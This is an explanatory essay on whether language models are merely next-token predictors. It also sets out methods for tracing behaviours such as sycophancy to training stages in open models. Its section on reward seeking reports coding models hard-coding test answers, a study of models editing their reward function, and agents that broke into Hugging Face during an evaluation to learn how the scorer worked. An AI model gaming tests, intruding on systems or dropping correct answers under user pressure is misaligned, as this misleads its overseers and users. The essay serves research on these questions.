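This view often appears together with the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", with no access to meaning. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that this is different from claiming that models only predict tokens. A predictor could in principle use meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words.

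The parrot claim comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data, using information about how these combine but none about what they mean. They argue that language pairs form with meaning, and that the training text supplies only form. They add that a human speaker intends to communicate something to a listener, whereas a model's training never involved sharing thoughts with anyone. In their view, readers are so used to looking for an intention behind words that they find one in generated text too. To support their account, they cite studies in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and showed that the models had been relying on them. The studies are evidence about the models of that time, but they can't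 show that every model trained on text must work this way.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a careful version of the predictor claim. When we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, he says, we are asking which words are likely to follow that question in human text. The model does the same thing when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned with "the Shire". The first answer is a fact about the world, the second is a line of verse and the third is a fact about a novel, but the difference matters only to the people reading them. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is therefore not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

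Shanahan says that language models represent an "unimaginably complex" distribution rather than pasting together fragments of their training data, and that predicting tokens is enough to solve some reasoning problems they have never seen. Suppose equal numbers of people love and hate a politician called Boris Frump. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult, while a model fine-tuned on the ratings of people told to prefer neutral answers might write "a well-known politician". According to Shanahan, we are asking the fine-tuned model what is likely to come next among words that raters would approve of, and it is still a model of human text, though a slightly skewed one.

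A reader of the essay by Boris the Brave offers another defense of the slogan, replying that people who use it know about reinforcement learning, but that many of the models' weaknesses still seem to come from pretraining. The reader says that the models' skills are "spiky" and depend heavily on the available data, and that they are better at reproducing good existing solutions than at general creativity. This claim is testable, and a result from OpenAI's o1 supports it, since the model still did better on ciphers when the answer was probable text. But the claim is about where a model's skills come from, and it doesn't imply that the model can only recite its training data, any more than a person can only recite what they studied.

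### From the objective to the mechanism

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Scott Alexander, 2026) argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet people can do sums without thinking about having children, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Likewise, the pretraining loss explains why a network contains the mechanisms it does, but those mechanisms may add numbers or count the characters in a line.

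Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off, because evolution corresponds better to the companies that design models. The closer human counterpart of next-token prediction is predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Neuroscientists may revise that theory, but the argument doesn't depend on it. One clear case in which selection for one thing produced a mechanism that does another is enough to show that we can't infer the mechanism from the objective.

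The analogy doesn't show what the mechanism is, though. Alexander thinks a language model's insides probably amount to a model of the world, as ours do, but that claim needs its own evidence. Experiments on rhymes and line breaks provide some for particular models and tasks.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned chat model is more than a predictor, while a base model that someone merely prompts to answer questions is still a predictor. They point out that a model also just multiplies and adds numbers, but nobody calls it "just a number cruncher", because its developers adjusted those numbers until it predicted tokens well. By the same reasoning, later training that adjusts the numbers until the model answers questions well gives it a further function. They compare the fine-tuned model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker added colours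 and moulds for children. The prompted base model is more like WD-40, which is still a product for displacing water, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker hardly changed the formula.

They also argue that the slogan explains too little. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction can't be why only the first can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. This example is weaker than the Play-Doh one, because a defender of the slogan can reply that the two models learned to predict different texts, which explains the difference.

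The training objective doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people whose writing it predicts, although some people conclude that it does. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) shows why. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, with the smaller one first. Whoever wrote the line "3233, 53, 61" only had to multiply 53 by 61, but a model that has read "3233" has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the model guesses evenly among the 16 primes that could be the smaller factor, its loss on that factor is log 16, or 2.77 nats. If it can factor 3233, the loss is zero. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper record what happened in the laboratory, but a model predicting that section has to work out the results before reading them.

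Yudkowsky then says that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do. Commenters objected that he had moved from a claim about the task to a claim about the trained system. One of them defended a narrower reading, that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant. That narrower claim is right, but training can fail to find an ability that the loss would reward. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT could not factor large numbers, and the path-finding experiments show that training can also fail in this way on a much easier problem.

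### From the output format to the mechanism

Another argument starts from the fact that a model writes one token at a time. Boris the Brave compares this to a spy who has to drive around a foreign city without attracting attention. Most drivers are going somewhere, so the most convincing approach is to pick a destination and plan a route, even though an observer sees only one turn at a time. This works better than just copying how often other drivers turn left or make U-turns.

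A program could answer the bridge question by looking up the opening year in the city archive and then reporting a probability of 1 for "In", followed by a probability of 1 for "1932". Its output would have the same format as a language model's, but the program would contain no statistics about words. We therefore can't tell from the format how either of them arrived at the year.

Shanahan's own discussion of logic supports this. He says we can trust a theorem prover because the steps of its computation mirror the steps of a valid argument. To trust a language model's reasoning in the same way, we would have to examine its internals and find a mechanism that does the same. He sensibly recommends caution until someone finds one, but whether such a mechanism exists is still an open question, and describing what the model does as "next-token prediction" doesn't settle it.

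### From "trained by reward" to "no longer a predictor"

Boris the Brave thinks that by the end of reward training, the model is not trying to predict any token in any meaningful sense, because it makes choices that lead to good outcomes overall.

We can check this on the bridge question, using the ideal fine-tuned model for a KL penalty of $\beta=0.5$:

| | Base model | After reward fine-tuning |
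|---|---|---|
| Probability of "In 1932" (true) | 20% | 65% |
| Average reward | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Loss on the original texts, in nats | 1.32 | 1.74 |

The fine-tuned model is worse at predicting what these writers said than a model that gave all four responses equal probability, which would have a loss of 1.39.

Shanahan suggests thinking of a fine-tuned model as a base model trained on extra texts that its raters would like. In this example, adding 128 texts that answer "In 1932" to every 100 of the originals would match all four of the fine-tuned model's shares exactly, including 148/228, or 65%, for the true answer. But nobody wrote those 128 texts, and the training never compared the model with them. We could invent a dataset to match any distribution, including one that always answers "In 1933". If an imaginary dataset is enough to make something a model of text, then every program that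 outputs probabilities is one, and the description doesn't distinguish a fine-tuned model from the rest.

A model trained with rewards still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but these probabilities no longer estimate how often the token follows in any existing body of text. They match the frequencies in the model's own samples, but that is true of any distribution we sample from. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, keeps the cross-entropy loss, so a model fine-tuned only in this way still estimates how often tokens follow in a real body of text, its example responses.

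Boris the Brave still goes too far. "Choices that lead to good outcomes" describes what the training selects for, so he infers the mechanism from the objective, which is the mistake he criticises in others. Researchers can also measure how much the mechanism changes. In the Qwen3 models that Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared, reward training rarely changed the most likely next token. That fits Shanahan's description, "slightly skewed", although the few changes accounted for most of the gain. Shanahan's description probably fits less well after long reward training without a KL penalty, where nothing in the objective keeps the model close to human text.

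### The predictor and the characters it writes

A different view of base models became popular among AI safety researchers after 2022. On this view, the model is a simulator, and the people in its text are characters it simulates. If a prompt begins a story about a smuggler, the model may write careful plans for crossing a border. The plans serve the smuggler's goals, but with a different prompt the same model would write equally careful plans for the customs officer. When the scene ends, the model stops simulating the smuggler, and nothing in it works to prevent that.

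A character's goals needn't be the model's goals, and the character's plans can be harmful even if the model has no fixed goal. The distinction between model and character also explains why a good predictor can write bad answers, since predicting a careless author accurately means reproducing that author's errors.

Yudkowsky rejects the word "simulator" along with "imitator". An actress who correctly guesses which mistakes you will make, and then makes them on stage, is less error-prone than you are. Working out who is speaking from a few sentences may also be harder than speaking as that person would, and describing the model as a neutral engine that runs characters leaves out this work. Yudkowsky's view and the simulator view are still compatible on the main point, because both separate the system that predicts from the person it predicts.

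Reward fine-tuning blurs the separation between the model and the role it plays. It scores the same assistant character across many conversations, so the weights come to favour that character whatever the prompt. Because this makes the role very hard to leave, it is harder to say that the goals belong only to the role. For example, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) treats conversations in which chatbots discuss their own consciousness as role play. It finds little reason to take the models' claims about themselves at face value, but also holds that current models are surely more than stochastic parrots.

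### Does training on reward make a model seek reward?

Training a model to get reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the algorithms don't imply such a goal. The score only scales the update, so a high score strengthens whatever computation produced the response, and the model need not represent the score at all. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

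Suppose a checker has rewarded "In 1932" many times. One model might now give that year because it retrieves facts about bridges more reliably, and another because it works out which answer the checker will accept. As long as the checker is right, both models write the same words and get the same score, so the reward can't favour one over the other. Their answers would differ only if the checker rewarded something other than the correct answer. For example, if the prompt revealed that the answer key misprinted the year as 1933, the second model would switch to 1933 and the first would not. Even this test is inconclusive, because a helpful model might also give 1933 if it believed the user wanted to match the key.

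Turner's critics reply that training selects for high scores, and that whenever a scorer is flawed, a model that aims at the score will get higher scores than one that aims at the task. With enough flawed scorers, training should therefore push towards models that aim at the score. This is a serious argument, but it requires training to come across such a model, and a model can instead learn to exploit each scorer's flaws as a separate habit.

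That first step is easier for a language model because it has been trained on text about rewards, graders and misbehaving AI systems before its first reward update. It can already produce reasoning such as "the tests only check these cases", which the reward can then strengthen. This weakens one reason for doubting that agents would come to value reward, which was that they would form other habits before they had any concept of it.

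A note added to Turner's essay in 2023 limits its argument to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, and names PPO and REINFORCE. Developers built the usual reward fine-tuning of language models from these methods, and GRPO is a close relative, so the argument is still relevant to language models, although some critics say it applies only to a narrow and largely outdated class of agents. The limit matters more for systems that search for a high score while they are running. Best-of-n selection, for example, optimises the score by construction, even if the model inside it does not seek a high score.

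### Models that attend to how they are scored

Coding models from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on this dispute. Asked for a function that adds two numbers, with tests for 2 + 2 and 3 + 5, a model may write code that returns 4 and 8 in those two cases and does nothing else. People often cite this kind of reward hacking as evidence against Turner. But the term covers both finding an unintended way to pass and caring about the score for its own sake. Hard-coded answers are clear evidence of the first, but we would expect them from optimising a flawed score whether or not the model has any concept of a score.

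Direct interference with the reward seems much rarer. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function, and it almost never did. This supports Turner's view only weakly, because a model could also pursue reward by choosing whichever answer it expects to score well, which would leave nothing to detect.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys. If that is right, the agents may have valued the score itself, or they may have been trying to find out what the task required.

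A model's written reasoning doesn't settle such cases either. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI. It may also seek the score as a means to something else. Better evidence would come from giving a model a real choice between a higher score and a finished task, in many different settings and without telling it to maximise the score.

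### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that readers misunderstood his earlier paper, and that he didn't intend words such as "just" and "really" to make a metaphysical claim. When he wrote that a model has no beliefs, he meant that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for it, even where we would use it for a person who said the same thing. For example, if we ask a person to check whether a pot is full of water, they can look and then change what they say. A simple chatbot can't do this. Systems come closer as they gain the ability to see images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot, and the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step.

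On this account, much of the disagreement over "belief" is about how to use the word, which no experiment on the network will settle. Experiments on the network also can't settle whether a system has communicative intent as Bender and colleagues define it, since one of their tests is whether the system or the organisation deploying it is accountable for the truth of its output. A change in the law could alter that accountability without changing the model's weights. Whether a fine-tuned model "is" a predictor is also largely a question of wording once everyone agrees on the numbers in the bridge table.

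Shanahan (2022) also claims that the internal mechanisms of a bare model can't be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This looks right for the bridge question, because the texts alone give no sign that 1932 is the true year, but wrong for arithmetic. A network that has learned to add can distinguish the true sentence 212 + 399 = 611 from the false 212 + 399 = 621 using the sentence alone. Researchers can find out whether a given network adds or has only memorised common sums by looking inside it and changing what they find. They can similarly test whether a given model would give up a finished task for a higher score, and the answer may differ between two models trained with the same algorithm.

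## How to trace a behaviour to its cause

A claim about what causes a model's behaviour has to be tested on that model. The tests below run roughly from least to most demanding. I apply each one to an invented case in which an assistant nearly always says 7 when people ask for a random number from 1 to 10, and someone blames the reward training. The behaviour resembles what West and Potts measured in Llama 3.1, but all the numbers in this case are made up.

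### State the claim as a number

The claim "the assistant can't be random" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the assistant answers 7 more than half of the time when given one exact prompt in a new conversation. If it chose evenly among ten numbers, it would answer 7 only 10% of the time.

The cause you find for a behaviour can depend on how you measure it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lineages, each a base model and the models trained from it. They found that two behaviours people call sycophancy arise at different stages in these models. The first is following a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already did this, and a professor's claim changed its answers more than a claim from a stranger who is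 usually wrong. The second is dropping a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason. The base models they could test mostly kept their answers, while every fine-tuned model dropped correct answers more often than its base.

### Change the decoding and keep the weights

The next test is to sample at temperature 1 without truncation and compare the result with the settings people normally use. If the share of 7s fell from 90% to 15%, the usual settings would be the cause. In the invented case, the model gives 7 a probability of 0.90 at temperature 1, so decoding isn't the cause. The cause could still be in the weights or in a hidden instruction, and this test doesn't identify which training stage is responsible.

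With 200 samples, the margin of error is about 4 points for a share near 90% and 7 points for one near 50%. Detecting a 10-point difference between two settings takes about 400 samples from each, and a 5-point difference takes about 1,600. If a behaviour never appears in $n$ samples, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Even thousands of samples from one prompt don't show how the model behaves on other prompts, so varying the wording is usually better than sampling the same prompt again.

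### Read the probabilities of fixed responses

Anyone who has the weights can give the model a complete response and read off its probability. This involves no sampling error, so one pass per response is enough. It also reveals changes in rare responses, such as a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which would probably go unnoticed in 100 samples. To measure how likely the model is to pick 7 as its random number, a tester would add up the probabilities of "7", "Seven", "I'll say 7" and other common wordings. The total will be too low if the tester leaves out a common wording.

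Yao and colleagues used probabilities to measure separately how much a model favours an answer and how much a user's claim shifts that preference. Suppose a claim shifts the log-odds by 2 nats towards a wrong option. The model will switch to that option if the right answer led by 1 nat (odds of 2.7 to 1), but not if it led by 4 nats (55 to 1). Fine-tuning multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20. A fine-tuned model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model even when the user's claim shifts the log-odds just as much.

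They also checked the probabilities against generated text. The most probable letter matched the letter the model wrote in at least 98.5% of cases, except for two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. This check only covers short answers. A model that reasons first may reach a different answer from the one that was most probable at the start.

### Compare checkpoints under the same decoding

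A behaviour that is already present in the base model points to pretraining, and a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints points to the stage between them. In the invented case, the probability of 7 is 0.30 in the base model, 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.90 after reward fine-tuning. If the other nine numbers are equally likely, changing the temperature has this effect:

| Share of 7s | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
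|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 62.3% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 85.8% | 100% |
| After reward fine-tuning | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |

Plain sampling (temperature 1) is the safest basis for comparing training stages, because lowering the temperature can change which stage appears to cause a problem. At temperature 1, reward fine-tuning adds 45 points and supervised fine-tuning adds 15. At temperature 0.5, reward fine-tuning adds only 14.1 points and supervised fine-tuning adds 23.5, so a tester would blame the wrong stage. At temperature 0, the base model already seems to have the whole problem.

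With 200 samples from each checkpoint, the 95% interval would be 37 to 53 points for the 45-point rise and 6 to 24 points for the 15-point rise. But even an exact measurement wouldn't show which part of a training stage mattered, because each stage combines an objective with particular data, prompts and amounts of training. Mixing two checkpoints within one response, as Zhang and colleagues did by replacing about 4% of the tokens, can show where in the text the difference arises.

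### Search the training data

If the supervised examples often answer such requests with 7, they may be the cause. A search should cover the whole dataset, including paraphrases, because a random sample of 100 examples has a 90% chance of missing something that occurs once in 1,000.

Reward fine-tuning is harder to search because the model writes the training text itself. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) could not score this stage's data for the open models they studied, because the developers had released the prompts and rewards but not the responses. Some of the listed prompts may also have taught the model nothing, since GRPO doesn't learn from a prompt whose responses all get the same score. *WildTrace* (2026), which tests methods for detecting training data, reran this stage of Olmo 3's training and recorded which prompts produced responses with unequal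 scores.

Finding matching examples in a training stage's data doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. A stage with no matching examples may still have caused it, because models can pick up habits from data that doesn't contain examples of them.

### Retrain with one thing changed

Retraining is the strongest and most expensive test, but it doesn't have to start from scratch. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed training a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model from released checkpoints, keeping the published settings but replacing some of the data.

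The invented case lacks this control. The evidence so far supports the claim that the reward stage raised the share of 7s from 45% to 90%, but it doesn't show that the scorer gives 7 higher scores than other numbers. To test that, the developers would repeat the stage from the same supervised checkpoint, with the same prompts and settings, but give every whole number from 1 to 10 the same score. If the share stays near 45%, the original scores for the numbers caused the rise. If it still reaches 90%, something else in the stage must have caused it, such as training on other prompts. Even if the scores caused the rise, they don't explain the whole habit, because the base model already produces 7 three times as often as it would if all ten numbers were equally likely.

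An easier check is to have the scorer rate all ten numbers. Raising the probability of 7 from 45% to 90% multiplies its odds by 11. In the tilted distribution that reward fine-tuning aims for, this requires 7 to score $\beta\log 11$, or $2.4\beta$, more than the other numbers. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap must be 0.24. If the scorer rates all ten numbers equally, the tilt can't explain the rise.

One run of each version may not be enough, because results can vary with the random seed. Three runs of each are a reasonable minimum if the expected difference is large. The result may still not hold for a much bigger model.

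### Tracing sycophancy in Olmo 3

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran most of these tests on the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct model. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, objected to the answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook gives another answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer at temperature 0. The model switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after RLVR. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error for each rate is at most about 3 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the jump.

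The DPO data contained no obvious cause. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in 11 of them, and none showed a model giving in to a false objection. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the sycophancy, although the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% in earlier work.

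Retraining was more informative. In almost half the pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that training favoured the smaller model's responses, the rate was 0.6%. The prompts and responses were the same in both runs, so the difference came from which response was labelled as preferred.

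The objective mattered too. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses produced less than half of the rise, while six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected responses produced at least as much as DPO. Nobody rated the Qwen pairs; the developers treated the larger model's response as the better one, so human taste for flattery doesn't explain this result.

DPO doesn't always have this effect. In Tülu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute, the official DPO stage slightly lowered the rate. When Blank and colleagues replaced its pairs with Qwen pairs, the rate more than doubled. All the models they trained had 7 or 8 billion weights, and they tested only one kind of sycophancy.

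Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion from three other tests on Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. On one test, the rate at which Olmo 3 abandoned correct answers rose from 60.5% to 63.8% during DPO. This test used stronger pressure, including arguments and citations, and the supervised model already gave in so often that the test may have missed some of the effect seen with milder objections.

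The 92% figure also makes the supervised stage look more important than it was. One of the three tests measures agreement with a user's opinions, and a neutral model would score 50%. The Olmo 3 base model scored 71.6%, already 88% of the score after DPO. A ratio of total scores doesn't show how much each stage added. On this test, supervised fine-tuning added 8.0 points, DPO 2.2 and RLVR 11.7.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on each moral question themselves, so that every checkpoint had the same verdict to defend. In most lineages, the average tendency to give in was present before post-training, but which questions a model gave in on was settled later. Using Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint to predict the questions on which it gave in removed 85% of the remaining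 error, while using a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. Pretraining can therefore account for much of how sycophantic a model is overall, while preference training determines which questions it gives in on.

### What can mislead the comparison

A base model may be unable to follow the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. If it gives a number in only half of its responses, and 30% of those numbers are 7, then only 15% of all its responses will be 7. Measured against that 15%, fine-tuning will seem to have had a larger effect than it did. Huang and Cai used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels that base models can follow. Yao and colleagues ran every model both with and without the template, and found that the template neither created nor removed the behaviour. They still had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of the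 conversation test, because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

Base models may also have learned from assistant conversations and synthetic reasoning. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model was 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict when the user stated an opposing opinion. That effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data was added. A comparison that starts with the finished base model would not show this increase.

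Distillation, or training on another model's output, can pass on that model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the supervised data they studied came from models that had already gone through preference training, so some of the behaviour they attribute to supervised fine-tuning may have started in another company's reward fine-tuning.

Commercial interfaces hide several things that a tester would need to control. The company may add a system prompt, fix or change the sampling settings, or update the model without changing its name. Outsiders usually can't get the base model or intermediate checkpoints. They can establish that a commercial assistant outputs 7 too often, and perhaps that a setting affects this, but they usually can't identify the training stage that causes it.

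Finally, a behaviour may have no single cause. Suppose that reward training straight from the base model raised the share of 7s only from 30% to 35%. Supervised fine-tuning alone would then add 15 points, reward training alone 5, and the two together 60. The remaining 40 points come from the interaction between the two stages, so it would be meaningless to assign each stage a percentage of the effect. Researchers can look for such interactions using Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

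### Models with open checkpoints

Outsiders can run the full procedure only on models whose developers release both the data and the checkpoints from each stage. The main options in late 2026 include:

| Model family | Released checkpoints | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Base; Think and Instruct versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR; RL-Zero | The base model has seen instruction data |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | Base, SFT, DPO and RLVR | An older training recipe |
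| Tülu 3 8B | SFT, DPO and RLVR | Starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public |
| SmolLM3 3B | Base, midtraining, SFT and preference training | No RLVR stage |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and final alignment | Reinforcement learning comes before DPO, so stages don't line up with Olmo's |
| Instella-MoE, 16B | Pretraining, midtraining, long-context training, SFT, DPO and RL | Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding |
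| Olmicro, 275M to 2.7B | Base models with intermediate checkpoints | No fine-tuned versions |

SFT means supervised fine-tuning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the exact checkpoint names for the OLMo and Tülu models, and *Represented but misread* (2026) does the same for Apertus. Instella-MoE was trained on AMD hardware, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release that also includes the training code and data mixtures. Olmicro is the newest of these families, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026).

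Studies that need only one checkpoint from before preference or reward training and one from after have more models to choose from. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, including Zephyr and InternLM2. All these open models are much less capable than the leading commercial ones, so a cause found in them is only a hypothesis about the commercial models.

### Common claims and how to test them

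| Claim | What it blames or credits | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "It only predicts the next word, so it can't plan" | Pretraining loss | Suppress the internal representation of a later word and see whether the words before it change |
| "Its errors must compound" | Generation from its own text | Insert mistakes into its earlier output and measure how often it recovers |
| "It believes the bridge opened in 1931" | The weights, though the evidence comes from greedy decoding | Sample at temperature 1, group answers by meaning and ask in several ways |
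| "It makes things up because sampling is random" | Decoding | Check whether the false answer is also the most common one |
| "Reinforcement learning taught it to reason" | Reward fine-tuning | Compare pass@k with the base model's at small and large $k$, and score format separately |
| "Human raters made it sycophantic" | Preference data | Use the same objections at every checkpoint, then retrain with the preference labels reversed |
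| "RLHF made its answers all alike" | Reward fine-tuning | Measure variety after every stage at temperature 1 |
| "RLHF made it overconfident" | Reward fine-tuning | Compare confidence with accuracy on the same questions before and after the stage |
| "It wants reward" | Reward fine-tuning | Make it choose between a higher score and a finished task, without telling it to maximise the score |
| "Its training makes it refuse" | Fine-tuning | Run the weights without the product's filters and system prompt, then compare checkpoints |
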